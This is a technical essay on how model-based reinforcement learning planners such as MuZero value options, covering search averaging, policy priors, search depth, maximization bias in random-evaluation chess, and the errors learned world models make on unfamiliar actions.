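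A search that considers only one predicted reply to each move can still work if the prediction is good. In *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024) built a chess program that, for each legal move, uses one engine to predict the opponent's reply and another to evaluate the resulting position. They found that the predicting engine should be at least as strong as the real opponent. A weak one may miss the refutation of a terrible move, and the program will then choose that move.

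### Chance nodes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) removed MuZero's restriction to one outcome per action. Its system, Stochastic MuZero, splits each step in two. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation before the environment responds. In backgammon, that is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state.

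The search tree has a different kind of node for each half. At a decision node, the search picks an action by MuZero's usual score. At a chance node, it samples an outcome from the model's learned probabilities. At the fork, the action "enter the hall" leads to a chance node with three branches, one for each sign. Each branch leads to a separate decision node with its own counts and best door, so the search can settle on door 1 under one sign and door 3 under another. The chance node averages the results. This average has the form of the economists' expected maximum, and with enough simulations it comes to 1.

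The system has to learn what the chance outcomes are. During training, an encoder network assigns the agent's next observation to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. DeepMind's *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022) uses 32 codes. The hall can be worth 1 only if no two of the three signs share a code. If two did, the agent would have to guess between two doors whenever that code came up, and the best plan would be worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

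Schrittwieser (2022), one of the developers of Stochastic MuZero, reports that it learned 21 chance outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, where nothing is random, it used just one and played as well as the original MuZero. It strongly outperformed MuZero at 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random.

Branching over outcomes uses up simulations. If 48 simulations go through the hall to a door, each sign gets about 16, and the search has to find the right door for each sign separately.

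### Averaging over doors

Even when a search finds the right door, MuZero and AlphaZero underestimate the value of having the options, because they average in the visits to wrong doors. In the earlier example with the sign on door 2, the average was 0.8 after the first ten simulations, two of which opened wrong doors, and rose to 0.92 after 50.

The hall is worth 1/3 without a sign, and the sign adds 2/3, for a total of 1. An estimate of 0.8 therefore recovers 70% of the option value. An agent using that estimate would choose the hall over a corridor worth 0.6, but would wrongly pass it up for a corridor worth 0.9.

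The average improves because the search visits the wrong doors less and less often. *UCT*, the algorithm that Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006, makes this easy to follow. It has no prior, and it always chooses the action with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c · √( ln N / N(a) )
```

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions. Once the search has found the prize, the right door has a score above 1. An empty door has an average of 0, so the search revisits it only if its second term is above 1, which requires N(a) < c² ln N. With c = √2, each empty door gets at most 10 of the first 100 visits and at most 19 of the first 10,000. The average for the hall is then at least 0.80 after 100 visits and at least 0.996 after 10,000. Kocsis and Szepesvári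 proved that UCT converges on the optimal answer when the horizon is finite or rewards are discounted.

The search's average can converge slowly when reaching the prize takes a series of right choices, and this is where averaging loses the most value. Suppose the prize is behind three halls in a row, each with its own sign and three doors, and the search sends 80% of its visits through the right door in each hall. Its average for the first hall is 0.8³, or 0.51, so the search ranks the corridor higher, at 0.6. In practice, the share would be below 80% in the later halls because fewer simulations reach them.

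A thorough search also needs far more computation as it looks further ahead. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes a forerunner of UCT called AMS, which takes N samples in every state it reaches. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to H ln N / N, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead, but its running time grows in proportion to (|A|N)^H, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions and 100 samples, looking two steps ahead takes about 90,000 units of work, and looking five steps ahead takes more than two trillion.

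Taking the maximum would give the right answer in the hall from the second simulation onwards, because opening a door once shows exactly what it is worth. In Go programs before AlphaGo, the search judged a position by playing it out more or less at random, and a few lucky playouts could make a bad move look best. Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring a winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. The maximum of rough estimates tends to be too high, while an average tends to be too low when it includes bad moves.

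In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom proposed a backup rule that starts as an average and moves towards the best move's value as the simulations add up. The search therefore relies on the maximum only when it has enough evidence to tell the moves apart. Coulom's program Crazy Stone used this rule and won a computer Go tournament. UCT, which appeared the same year, kept the plain average, as AlphaZero and MuZero later did.

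Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best search for an agent choosing its next action. The hall example suggests one reason to take them seriously. An imagined visit to an empty door uses only computing time, so a search could explore the doors evenly and still return the value of the best one. A search that averages can't do this, because every visit to an alternative lowers its estimate of the hall's value.

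### What happens when the prior is wrong

AlphaZero and MuZero also depend on the policy prior. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the search does with it. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution to this problem:

```
choose y to maximize   Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(prior, y)

where   λ = c √N / (|A| + N)
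```

Here y is a set of probabilities for the actions, and q(a) is the search's current value for action a. The first term is higher when y gives more probability to actions with high q(a). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the prior. It grows without limit as y approaches zero for an action that the prior allows, so the solution always gives such an action some probability. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the KL term counts. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many simulations.

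The search's average value for the hall is therefore close to the value of a policy partway between the prior and always choosing the best door. After 50 simulations with an even prior, λ is about 0.17 and the formula gives the right door a probability of about 90%. The search gave that door 92% of its visits.

Now suppose the prior gives the right door only 1% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. If every door's value were already known, this would hardly matter, because the formula would still put 84% on the right door with N at 50. But the search has to open a door to learn its value, and an unvisited door counts as 0 until then. The two empty doors also have a value of 0, so only the second part of MuZero's score separates the three. The right door gets its first visit when 0.01 is greater than 0.495/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to each of the others. That happens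 when n reaches 49, so the search opens empty doors 98 times before it opens the one the sign points to.

The table shows the average value of the hall under one sign, using MuZero's scoring rule and an accurate model.

| Simulations | Right door has a prior of 1/3 | Right door has a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

With 50 simulations, the search gives the hall a value of 0, which is below the 1/3 an agent could get by guessing. The hall's value overtakes the corridor's 0.6 after about 250 simulations, and a search from the fork would need that many for each sign. Taking the maximum would also give 0 for the first 98 simulations and then jump to 1.

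A decent alternative makes the right door even harder to find. If each of the two favoured doors held a guaranteed reward of 0.5, and the search kept values on a scale from 0 to 1, the search would not visit the door with the full prize until after about 1,600 simulations.

Training can then lower the prior on an unvisited door even further, because a door with no visits gives the prior a target of 0. MuZero counters this by adding random noise to the prior during training, but only for actions at the root of the tree. The noise can therefore help when the agent is in the hall, but it doesn't change the prior on the doors when the agent is planning from the fork.

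Grill and colleagues proposed replacing the visit shares with the exact solution to their formula and sampling actions from it during the search. As long as every door looks equally bad, the solution equals the prior, so each simulation has a 1% chance of trying the right door. Fifty simulations would find it about 40% of the time. Once they did, the solution would immediately shift most of the probability to that door.

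"Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization" compares a scaled-down MuZero with a version that replaces visit shares with the exact solution to the policy optimization problem that the search approximates. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified version did far better with five simulations per move, and the two performed about equally well from 24 simulations upwards. With five simulations, most of the gain came from training the prior on the exact solution. MuZero's five visits could cover only a fraction of the actions, and the visit shares gave the network no information about the rest. The experiment doesn't measure option value directly, but it supports the idea that a small search can miss good actions because it never tries them.

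### How far ahead the search looks

Even a search that tries every action, represents every sign and takes the maximum has to stop somewhere and rely on the critic. If the critic's value is always within e of the optimal value, how much of that error reaches the root?

One step above the leaves, the search works out the value of each action as the reward plus γ times the average value of what may follow. The rewards are exact, and an average of numbers that are each wrong by at most e is itself wrong by at most e. So each action's value is wrong by at most γe. Taking the maximum doesn't increase this, because if no number in a list moves by more than γe, the largest can't either. Each further step back to the root multiplies the error by γ again. For an exact search of depth h:

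```
error at the root  ≤  γ^h · e
```

The agent loses reward only if the errors make it choose the wrong action. At worst, its chosen action looks better than it is by γ^h e, and the best action looks worse by the same amount, so one choice can cost at most 2γ^h e. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step from now on. Adding up the discounted losses gives a bound on the total:

```
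lost reward  ≤  2 · γ^h · e / (1 − γ)
```

With a discount factor of 0.97, the factor γ^h is 0.86 at depth 5 and 0.22 at depth 50. If e is 0.1, the agent could lose up to 5.7 in total reward at depth 5 and 1.5 at depth 50. MuZero's discount factor in Atari is 0.997, which makes depth much less effective. The factor γ^h is then still 0.86 at depth 50 and falls to 0.22 only at a depth of about 500. Board games have no discounting, so searching deeper removes the critic's error only on lines that reach the end of the game.

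These bounds describe an exhaustive search, and MuZero's search is far from exhaustive. With 18 actions, there are 324 two-step action sequences, but MuZero runs only 50 simulations. It explores a few sequences more deeply by ignoring most of the others, so it can also miss good actions well within its horizon.

The bound can also mislead about what depth does for option value. Suppose the hall is ten steps beyond the fork, the discount factor is 0.97, and the agent has always guessed at the doors, so its critic values the hall at 1/3. At the fork, the hall's true value is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, and the critic's estimate is a third of that, about 0.25. A depth-5 search from the fork stops halfway along the passage and uses the critic's estimate there, which also comes to about 0.25 after discounting, so the search corrects none of the critic's error. The error is smaller at the root than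 at the leaf, as the bound guarantees, but only because the root is further from the prize.

At search depth 11, the agent opens the doors and its estimate jumps to 0.74. It would do nearly as well if the reward were another ten steps behind the door. Once the agent has gone through a door, it has no more choices to get wrong, so even a critic trained on careless behaviour can give roughly the right value. The search therefore only needs to look past the choice that the critic undervalues, not all the way to the reward.

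This may help to explain why shallow searches often do well. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents with the tree depth limited to one, two, three or five steps, or left unlimited. The limit made little difference in most of their environments. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in 9 by 9 Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level impossible. Deeper trees improved performance in Go, Sokoban and Ms. Pacman, but reduced it in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. These agents used search throughout training, so their networks had many chances to learn from earlier searches, and the results don't show how well a two-step search would do with an untrained critic.

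With a strong evaluator, a little lookahead can do much better than the worst-case bound suggests. Gundawar and colleagues built a chess player that looks one move ahead and then relies on an existing engine's evaluation. Using Stockfish's evaluations, it beat Stockfish by very large margins at short time limits and by smaller margins at longer ones. Looking several moves ahead generally helped a little more. Their theory predicts that, as the evaluator approaches perfection, the error left after lookahead shrinks faster than the evaluator's own error.

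The size of e depends on which leaves the search visits. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, and an agent that then took the action with the highest value did substantially worse than one that followed the prior. They suggest that the critic is least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes, all of which a breadth-first search evaluates. They expect random shooting to have the same problem in environments with few rewards. So although the prior can hide a good action from the search, it also keeps the search away from positions the critic hasn't been trained to evaluate.

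## Why does lookahead favour positions with more moves even when its evaluations are random?

A search can favour positions with many moves even if its evaluations are random. Beal and Smith (1994) demonstrated this in *Random Evaluations in Chess* with a program that looked ahead a fixed number of moves and gave each position at the end of its search a random number. The program played at random when it looked one move ahead, but it rapidly became stronger as the depth increased.

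### Chess with random scores

The program passed its random numbers back up the tree by *minimax*, the standard rule for two-player games. A position takes the highest value among its successors on the program's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. Each move by either side adds one to the depth.

A program that searches deeper also finds more checkmates, which would give it an unfair advantage over a random player. Beal and Smith therefore chose an opponent that searched to the same depth but scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties at random. It found the same checkmates and otherwise moved at random. Smith (2000) reprints the paper with the full results in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. The last column counts a draw as half a win.

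| Depth | Games | Wins for random scores | Wins for zero scores | Draws | Result for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Beal and Smith stopped unfinished games after 200 moves and gave the win to the side with more material, but fewer than 5% of games at depth 2 or more lasted that long. The winning program was still extremely weak compared with one that used even a very simple chess evaluation.

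Random scores also helped programs with a little chess knowledge. In another set of matches, both sides counted material, and one used random numbers to break ties between positions with equal counts. That side scored 82% at depth 4 but only 64% at depth 5. Smith attributes the drop to the material count, which swings depending on which player makes the last move in the search.

Neither program stored a value for mobility, the chess term for having many moves available. The preference came from the search.

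### Where the preference comes from

Suppose each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n scores is below x only if all n of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The averages follow from that:

```
expected highest of n scores = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)
expected lowest of n scores  = 1 / (n + 1)
```

If the program makes the last move in the search, a position with one move is worth 0.5 on average, a position with three is worth 0.75 and a position with ten is worth 0.91. If the opponent makes the last move, the averages are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.09. The program therefore tends to choose moves that leave it more moves and its opponent fewer.

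At depth 1 each legal move gets a single random number, so all moves are equally likely to be chosen. At depth 2 each of the opponent's replies gets a random number, and a move's score is the lowest number among its replies. Suppose one move allows two replies and another allows ten. The lowest of the twelve numbers is equally likely to belong to any reply, so ten times out of twelve it belongs to the move that allows ten, and the program chooses the move that allows two.

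At depth 3 the program's later choices matter too. If the opponent has three replies, the average value is 0.58 when each reply leaves the program three moves and 0.84 when each leaves it ten.

Favouring positions with more moves helps in chess because mobility tends to go with winning. Smith suggests that such positions also tend to have more winning moves. The preference would be useless or harmful in a game where extra moves were mostly blunders.

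In *An Answer*, a reply to a reader's question about the experiment, Beal (1994) distinguishes the effect from counting the moves available at the end of the search. With random scores, the number of moves at every depth of the tree affects the result. Beal guessed that in very deep searches random scores might do better than a count at the end. In Go, the number of legal moves falls steadily for both players, whoever is winning, so Beal expected random scores to help only if the evaluation also included captured stones, but had not tested this.

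### When the preference is reliable

Levene and Fenner tried to explain the chess results mathematically. In *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995), they showed that a program that scores positions at random plays better at depth 2 than at depth 1 if moves that leave the opponent fewer choices are better. They extended this result to any depth in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001).

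Their main result compares moves where one "dominates" another, meaning that at every later turn the search covers, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the program no fewer. If the number of choices differs at any of these turns, the program is more likely to choose the dominating move. The proof assumes that, after a given move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of choices.

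In one example, move A allows the opponent two replies, each leaving the program three moves, while move B allows three replies, each leaving the program two moves. With finely graded random scores, the program chooses A about three times in four.

Domination doesn't guarantee that deeper search helps, so Levene and Fenner assume that every move is either good or bad, and that good moves lead to much more choice for the program and much less for the opponent as the search deepens. They then show that, if the scores have enough possible values, a program wins more often than not against a version of itself that searches at least two moves less deeply. They expect real games to satisfy these assumptions only approximately.

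When neither move dominates, the program's choice can depend on details that have nothing to do with the game. Suppose B now allows only one reply, which again leaves the program two moves. B restricts the opponent more, but A gives the program more choice later. The program is slightly more likely to favour A if the random scores can only be 1 or 2, and more likely to favour B if they can take three or more values.

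Search depth can also reverse the preference. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, consider moves after which both players always have the same number of choices. Suppose a narrow move leads to three choices at every turn and a broad move to ten. At depth 2, the narrow move is worth 0.25 on average and the broad one 0.09. At depth 3, the narrow move is worth 0.58 and the broad one 0.75. Levene and Fenner proved that in deep enough searches the program is almost certain to choose the broad move at odd depths, where it moves last, and the narrow one at even depths, where the opponent does. They leave open whether this is related to the odd–even swings that programmers see in practice.

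### The same effect with noisy estimates

When an agent plans alone, no opponent takes minimums, so random errors bias its estimates only upwards. The highest of several estimates is likely to be one that errs upwards, so the maximum will be too high on average even if each estimate is right on average. In reinforcement learning this is called *maximization bias*. Decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*, because the choice that looked best turns out, on average, to be worse than its estimate. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) makes the related point that a game search that stops early applies minimax to estimates, which is different from estimating the minimax value.

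In the three-door hall without its sign, each door is worth 1/3 and having a choice adds nothing. If the planner's estimate for each door has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, the highest of the three errors averages 0.3, so the planner values the hall at 0.63 on average. About 62% of the time, it chooses the hall, worth 1/3, over the corridor's certain 0.6. With ten such doors, the hall's estimated value would average 0.82.

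This looks like option value because the calculation has the same form. With real option value, the average is over what the agent might learn before it chooses, but here it is over the planner's own errors, which contain no information about where the prize is.

We can tell the two apart by making the estimates more accurate. The table shows the average value the planner gives the hall as the largest possible error shrinks.

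| Largest error | Hall without a sign | Hall with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Without the sign, the apparent gain from having three doors falls from 0.30 to zero. The real gain of 2/3 when there is a sign remains, because errors of this size rarely change which door looks best.

An experimenter could run the same test on a trained agent by averaging the values of several separately trained critics. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error. If the agent's preference for states with many actions then fades, the preference was at least partly due to noise. The test can miss errors that all the critics share. The experimenter could also remove the sign and update the agent's model to match. Any value the planner still gives to the choice of doors must then come from error.

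Q-learning and Dyna-Q are especially prone to this bias because they store the maximum and use it to update earlier states. An overestimate for the hall spreads back to the fork, and Dyna-Q can spread it without another real visit. AlphaZero and MuZero average over their simulations, which tends to reduce the bias. Trying every action makes it more likely that the highest estimate is an unreliable one, which may partly explain why MuZero did so badly with breadth-first search.

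### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

One remedy is a *double estimator*, in which the planner keeps two independent estimates of each door's value. It uses one set of estimates to choose a door and the other to value it. A door may be chosen because its estimate in the first set was too high, but that doesn't affect the error in the second set.

In the hall without a sign, the double estimator gives an average of 1/3 however large the errors are. With the sign and errors of up to 0.3, it gives 1. With errors of up to 0.6, the planner picks a wrong door about 3% of the time, and the average drops to 0.97. The double estimator can therefore give too low a value, because it sometimes evaluates a choice that isn't the best one.

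Double Q-learning applies this idea with two tables, A and B. When it updates A, it uses A to choose the next action and B to value it:

```
a* = the action with the highest Q_A(s',a')
Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s',a*) − Q_A(s,a) ]
```

A coin toss decides which table to update at each step, so each table gets about half the updates. The correction is only partial if the two tables have similar errors, for example because they learned from the same few lucky visits.

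The same remedy would remove the random-score chess program's advantage over random play, which comes entirely from the bias that misleads a planner in the hall without a sign. If the program used one set of random numbers to pick the line of play after each move and another to score where that line ended, each move would get a single fresh random number, and the program would go back to playing at random.

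### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Errors can also build up over many levels of search. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed this with a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. Players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until a single square remains. The player who made the last cut wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0.

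Nau's program evaluated a position by counting the 1s. Nau then calculated how often the program would find the right move when one of two moves won and the other lost. With 15 moves left, it was right 58.8% of the time at depth 1, 56.3% at depth 5 and 50.1% at depth 13, barely better than chance. At depth 14, the search reached enough of the ending to choose correctly every time.

The deeper searches made worse decisions even though they used much more accurate evaluations. With three moves left, a depth-1 search was right 95% of the time, so poor evaluations near the end of the game can't explain the worse decisions.

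Nau suspected the cause was the independence of the squares' values. In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, but in Pearl's game neighbouring positions have unrelated values. To test this, Nau kept the rules but changed how the board was filled. Nau assigned +1 or −1 at random to each branch of the game tree, and made a final square a 1 if the branches leading to it had a positive total. Positions that shared most of their history now tended to have similar values. In simulations with 14 moves left, the program was right 87.7% of the time at depth 1 and 98.1% at depth 12.

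Beal's 1980 analysis also predicted that search would make evaluations less reliable. But when Beal changed the model so that sibling positions were more likely to share a value, it predicted that search would help, and that deeper search would help more (Beal, 1999, *The Nature of Minimax Search*).

This is a good reason not to apply Pearl's game directly to chess or to a trained planner. But it doesn't explain away Beal and Smith's results, because their scores were also independent. Their program benefited from the uneven chess tree, in which some moves lead to more options than others. In Pearl's game every position offers the same number of moves, and Levene and Fenner conjecture that such uniform trees are one cause of the pathology.

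This bias also occurs in real games. In their 2023 review, Levene and Fenner describe an experiment in which Sadikov and colleagues added errors to the evaluation of the chess endgame of king and rook against king. Deeper search made the values less accurate but the choice of move better. The bias had shifted the values of all the moves by about the same amount, so it didn't change their order. A planner comparing the corridor with the hall is less protected from the bias, because independent errors inflate the value of the hall's three doors but leave the corridor's single reward unbiased. If the doors' estimates all had the same error, having three of them would add no bias.

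## Can a learned model value options the agent has never taken?

The errors in the hall without a sign were random, so more accurate estimates would remove them. A learned model's errors are systematic and tend to be largest for actions the agent seldom takes. Looking ahead should improve most on stored estimates for these same actions.

### A model can be right about one policy and wrong about the rest

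A planner doesn't need a perfect copy of its environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a weaker requirement. Choose a set of policies Π and a set V of functions that give each state a number. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for those sets if one Bellman update gives the same result in both:

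```
Σ_a π(a|s) [ r̃(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p̃(s'|s,a) v(s') ]
   =  Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) v(s') ]

for every state s, every policy π in Π and every function v in V
```

The tildes mark the model's rewards and probabilities. A small network can then ignore details that don't affect value. In a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and found that those trained this way led to better policies than those trained to predict the next state.

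The saving means that the model can be wrong about actions that the chosen policies never take. In a maze with 100 squares and four actions, where any action might lead to any square, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. If Π contains a single policy that always takes the same action in a given square, the equation determines at most a quarter of them, however many functions V contains, because it doesn't involve the other three actions in each square. Adding policies to Π and functions to V rules out more models, until only the true one is left.

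In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the set V and required only that the model give the correct value function for each policy in Π. A model they trained to match every policy's values in the four-room maze still contained diagonal moves that the real maze forbids. They proved that planning with a model that meets this requirement gives an optimal policy if Π contains every deterministic policy. If even one is missing, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

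MuZero's training has a much narrower guarantee, which covers only the agent's current policy. Grimm and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version, minimizing the loss also minimizes this kind of error for that policy, assuming the critic's errors are fairly smooth.

Suppose the policy guesses which door to open. A model that predicts 1/3 for each door under every sign gives the correct value for this guesser in all three versions of the hall. For an agent that follows the sign, the same model's value is too low by 2/3, which is the whole option value. MuZero's training would correct this mistake when the agent plans from inside the hall, because it compares predicted and real rewards after each action and a guesser eventually opens every door. The training can't make this comparison for a door the agent never opens.

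### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic, so the model's inability to represent chance can't explain the errors.

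Their measure compares the rewards u that the model predicts for a sequence of h actions with the rewards r that those actions actually produce, and it leaves out the critic.

```
error = | Σ_k γ^k (u_k − r_k) |     for k = 0, …, h − 1
```

They first tested the model on the agent's own behaviour, which had produced the training data. The errors were close to zero over short action sequences and grew steadily up to the longest sequences used in training, which were ten actions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy it had the most data on.

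Next they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer later in training, possibly because the agents' behaviour had become more predictable by then.

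Most of the unlikely action sequences are bad, though, and a planner may not need to know exactly how bad. He et al. therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five actions bring too little reward to distinguish the policies. At a horizon of 50 actions, the errors were much larger and the pattern was stronger.

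This result bears most directly on option value. If the model gives a better policy the wrong value, searching the model more deeply won't reveal that the policy is better.

### Searching without the prior

He and colleagues then let the agents plan. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the critic's estimates at the leaves with random playouts inside the model. They ran the search once with the agent's own prior and once with a uniform prior, and they call the second version free search. They then repeated both searches with the true environment in place of the model.

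Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but it needed more simulations than free search with the true model and never performed as well. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When the search used the prior again, enough simulations made the agent better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never beat the prior.

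The prior reduces the number of simulations the search needs, whichever model it uses. But the gap between searching with and without the prior was generally wider for the learned model, and extra simulations did not close it quickly. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues checked the imagined trajectories and found smaller value errors when the prior guided the search. They conclude that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate, which makes sense because the prior and the model both learn from the agent's own behaviour.

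The test is harder than normal play. When the critic evaluated the leaves of the search, the same agents did substantially better by planning than by following the prior, at every stage of training. But the critic probably has the same weakness, and Hamrick and colleagues gave that weakness as the reason MuZero collapsed under breadth-first search.

An untried option can raise the value of a state only if the search visits it and the model or critic then values it correctly. The search seldom visits such options when the prior guides it, and if the prior is removed, it visits them but gets unreliable value estimates. The options that MuZero can value well are therefore mostly ones that the agent already uses. Search without the prior also tends to settle on actions that the model overrates, because of the optimizer's curse.

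This limit eases as the agent learns. Each new action it actually takes adds data, and the model is fairly accurate close to current behaviour, so the policy can improve in small steps. MuZero went from random to superhuman play in this way. An option that yields reward only after several unfamiliar moves in a row is much harder to find.

### Training the model to predict more

He et al. warn that their results may not carry over to models trained with additional objectives, such as *reconstruction* or *consistency*. In reconstruction, the network has to recreate the screen or board from its hidden state. In consistency, the model's predicted hidden state has to match the one the network computes from the next real observation.

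Hamrick and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero and got a more faithful model, but planning contributed in much the same way as before. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used reconstruction in two board games, 9 by 9 Go and Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), and both reconstruction and consistency in three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They turned the imagined states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures blurred somewhat but stayed close to the real positions even over long sequences. In the Atari games, the pictures drifted from the real frames beyond about five steps, the length that training covers.

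Guei and colleagues also ran the finished networks on games from the start of training, and the errors were generally larger than on recent games. The networks' training memory held only the latest 40,000 board games or one million Atari frames, so a model can apparently lose accuracy about what the agent used to do. It may be little more accurate about an option the agent tried early and then dropped than about one the agent never tried.

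These errors sometimes do little harm to a search because it averages many values. In Go, the model's overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, but in Pong averaging made no difference. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, while in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations. Averaging can't correct the value of an unfamiliar action that the model consistently overrates. These searches followed the prior, so they provide little evidence about such actions.

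Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies directly. They stored the agent's past policies with their value functions, and trained the model to get those values right too. This improved the median score on 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount. The method helps the model retain what it has learned about old behaviour, but the set still excludes policies the agent has never followed.

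### Knowing when the model is guessing

One way to find where a learned model is likely to be wrong is to train an *ensemble* of models that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

Suppose three models predict rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 behind an untried door. The average is 0.6, the same as for the corridor, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. A cautious agent might subtract the standard deviation, value the door at 0.27 and take the corridor. A curious agent might add it, value the door at 0.93 and try it. Researchers use both rules, and the cautious one is common when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It protects the agent from the model's mistakes, but it also removes much of the value of any untried option.

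Other methods detect predictions that can't be right. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that imagine a target state and then plan to reach it. Most of them accepted imagined targets that they could never reach. Zhao trained a separate network to estimate whether each target was feasible and reject those that weren't, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector that finds suspicious patches in a predicted scene and either corrects them immediately or saves the case for retraining.

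These checks should work best when the model's mistake looks strange. They may miss a plausible prediction that belongs to a different action.

Lo and colleagues limit the damage in another way. Their models predict only the reward on the way to a nearby subgoal and the discounted chance of getting there. The agent uses the resulting values Φ to adjust its reward:

```
adjusted reward = r + γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)
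```

Along any path, the Φ terms cancel except at the two ends, so this adjustment doesn't change which policy is optimal. A bad model can slow learning or send the agent the wrong way for a while, but the optimal policy still depends on the real rewards. The method was fairly robust to model errors, but it could do harm when the subgoals were very badly chosen.

### Do newer world models do better?

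Recent work often calls a learned model a *world model*, especially when it predicts images or video. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several world models on tasks where each position and each action is familiar from the training data, but the combinations are rare.

In Push-T, for example, a model learns from recordings of an expert who pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The expert nearly always heads for the block. In Avoid-T, the agent has to move around without touching it. Both tasks have the same physics and use the cross-entropy method for planning. The table shows the success rates as percentages. The model in the last column received the objects' true positions instead of images.

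| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 16.7 |

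Three of the four image-based models did far worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T. The exception, the Sensorimotor World Model, is also trained to predict which action led from one state to the next, so its hidden states must represent what actions change. That was enough for Avoid-T, but not for Stack-T or Extract-Peg, which involve contact with the object.

Nam and colleagues suggest how a model can go wrong here. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the model can fit the recordings by predicting what usually happens next:

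```
p̃(s'|s,a)  ≈  Σ_b π(b|s) p(s'|s,b)
```

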